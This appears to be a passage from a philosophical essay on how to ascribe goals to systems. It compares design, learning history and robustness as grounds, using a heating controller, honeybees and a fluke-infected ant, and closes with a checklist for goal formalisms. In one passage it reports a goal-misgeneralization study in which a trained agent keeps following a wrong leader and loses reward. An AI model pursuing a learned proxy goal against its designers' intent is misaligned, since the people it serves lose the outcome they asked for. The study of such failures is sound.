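She asks whether the controller is broken. Shea argues that a system can fail without any broken part when its environment differs from the one in which selection or learning established its function. A repairman might test the sensor, the network and the boiler and find that each works as it did in the factory. If training selected for room temperature, the controller is still failing at its job, and someone has to move the sensor or retrain the network to restore its performance.

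It is easy to answer one of these questions with evidence about another. Probably the most common mistake is to predict a system's behaviour from its designer's goal. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and earned rewards only for doing so. During training it could follow an expert that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following the bot and lost more and more reward. Someone predicting from the designers' goal would have expected it to stop after a penalty or two, since it could observe its own rewards.

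This error can be worse than having no prediction. An agent that moved at random, or did nothing, would usually have scored 0 or 1. The trained agent scored well below zero because it used its skill at getting around obstacles to follow the wrong leader. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it only got stuck near the top of the map. Someone who assumes that a system either does what its designers want or breaks down would prepare only for breakdown.

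The opposite mistake is to treat success by the structural standard as proof that the system does what was asked. Suppose the firm monitors its controllers remotely, sees a steady reading of 20 degrees, and tells the tenant that her heating works perfectly. The data accurately record the reading, but the tenant asked about the room, whose temperature may differ from it.

Evolutionary explanations can cause a similar confusion. Okasha discusses worker honeybees that eat eggs laid by other workers. Biologists may say that the bees want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. This is harmless as a way of explaining why the behaviour evolved, but Okasha says that the bee doesn't actually want anything and is acting on hormonal impulses. Someone who took the wish literally might expect the bees to find another way to favour the queen's offspring if eating eggs stopped working, but the evolutionary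 explanation gives no reason to expect that.

### Do mixed accounts resolve the conflicts?

One might hope to avoid choosing by combining the grounds. Shea does this in his theory of what representations below the level of beliefs and desires are about. He calls an outcome a task function of a system if it meets two conditions:

1. The system produces the outcome robustly, in response to a range of different inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions.
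2. Producing the outcome has contributed to the evolutionary success of such systems, has led this system through learning to produce it again, or has helped an organism to persist. Alternatively, someone designed the system to produce the outcome.

The first condition concerns structure, and the second concerns history or a designer. Shea requires both to have held when selection or learning established the outcome, so a system can later fail robustly. In the training buildings, the controller robustly kept rooms at 20 degrees. If the reward depended on the room's temperature, keeping rooms at 20 is a task function by learning as well as by design, and a room at 16 is a failure by both standards.

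If the reward depended on the sensor, the controller has two task functions under the theory. It has the function of keeping the reading at 20 because of learning, and of keeping the room at 20 because of design. It can't do both in the new building.

Shea accepts that functions can conflict like this, as Garson does for addiction. In one of Shea's examples, somebody uses a glow-worm as a switch that turns on the heating when it gets dark. The worm then has a function by design that is unrelated to why its ancestors glowed.

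Shea nevertheless concludes that robustness, a history of benefit and inner tracking occur together in nature more often than chance would predict. Evolution and learning tend to favour outcomes that a system can reach in many conditions, and a good way to reach an outcome robustly is to have inner states that keep track of the surroundings. Staying alive also gives an animal time to learn to do things more reliably. Because these features occur together, we can infer a good deal else about a system from knowing that it has them, whereas we can infer very little from knowing that something weighs less than 10 kilograms.

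This explains well why the grounds usually agree, and why people can talk about "the" goal of an animal without saying which ground they mean. It doesn't settle the cases where the grounds disagree. Shea says only that explanations in terms of representation have less merit in those cases. That is enough for a theory of representation, which can allow a system several functions, but a formalism that must return one goal also needs a ranking of the grounds. The controller succeeds if learning takes priority over design, and fails if design takes priority. The mixture gives no reason to prefer either ranking, but the tenant's question does, because she is asking for a warm room.

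According to Okasha, biologists may treat a whole evolved organism as an agent with a goal only if it has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its fitness. Where this roughly holds, describing the organism as pursuing a goal captures a real pattern that a list of functions would miss, even if the description isn't literally true.

An ant infected by a certain liver fluke lacks this unity. Each evening it climbs to the tip of a blade of grass and clamps itself there, where a sheep may eat it, which the fluke needs to complete its life cycle. The ant's foraging serves its own survival while its climbing serves the fluke, so no single goal explains both. Okasha also imagines a gene that makes a mouse kill those of her pups that don't carry it. Such a gene could spread, so the killing would have an evolutionary explanation, but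 no goal of the mouse would explain it.

We can apply his condition to machines. Suppose an electricity company installs an override that switches off our building's heating whenever power is expensive. The controller and the override together behave like the infected ant, and describing two goals is more informative than looking for a compromise that fits both. But the condition doesn't help with the original cold room, where the controller's parts all work together smoothly. The conflict there is between different standards for judging what the parts do, and we can't determine which standard to use from how well the parts work together.

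Shea's theory therefore explains why grounds rarely conflict, and Okasha's condition shows when to stop looking for a single goal. We still need to say which question an ascription is meant to answer.

### A checklist for a proposed formalism

1. **Which question is the goal supposed to answer?** If the authors want to predict a system's behaviour and also to certify that it does what was asked, they need two separate ascriptions.
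2. **Which ground does it actually use?** Apply it to the controller in the cold room, then to the accidental duplicate, then to the controller with an owner who wants 16 degrees. If the verdict changes for the duplicate, the formalism relies on history or a maker. If a mere change in what the owner wants alters the verdict, it relies on somebody's intention.
3. **Can the goal stay at 20 while the room is at 16?** If the ascribed goal always moves to whatever the system achieves, the formalism can't be used to find malfunctions.
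4. **What would distinguish this goal from its closest rival?** Ask whether anyone has observed the system in a case where the two come apart, as the reading and the room do beside the radiator.
5. **Does it separate inability from a different goal?** Look for a test of what the system could do with a little tuning or better information.
6. **What happens when the grounds disagree?** The formalism may return several goals, rank the grounds or return no goal. A ranking needs a reason that comes from the question being asked.
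7. **Whose goals does it leave unexplained?** If the answer is a designer's or an owner's, find out whether the authors have another account of those goals or have simply stopped there.
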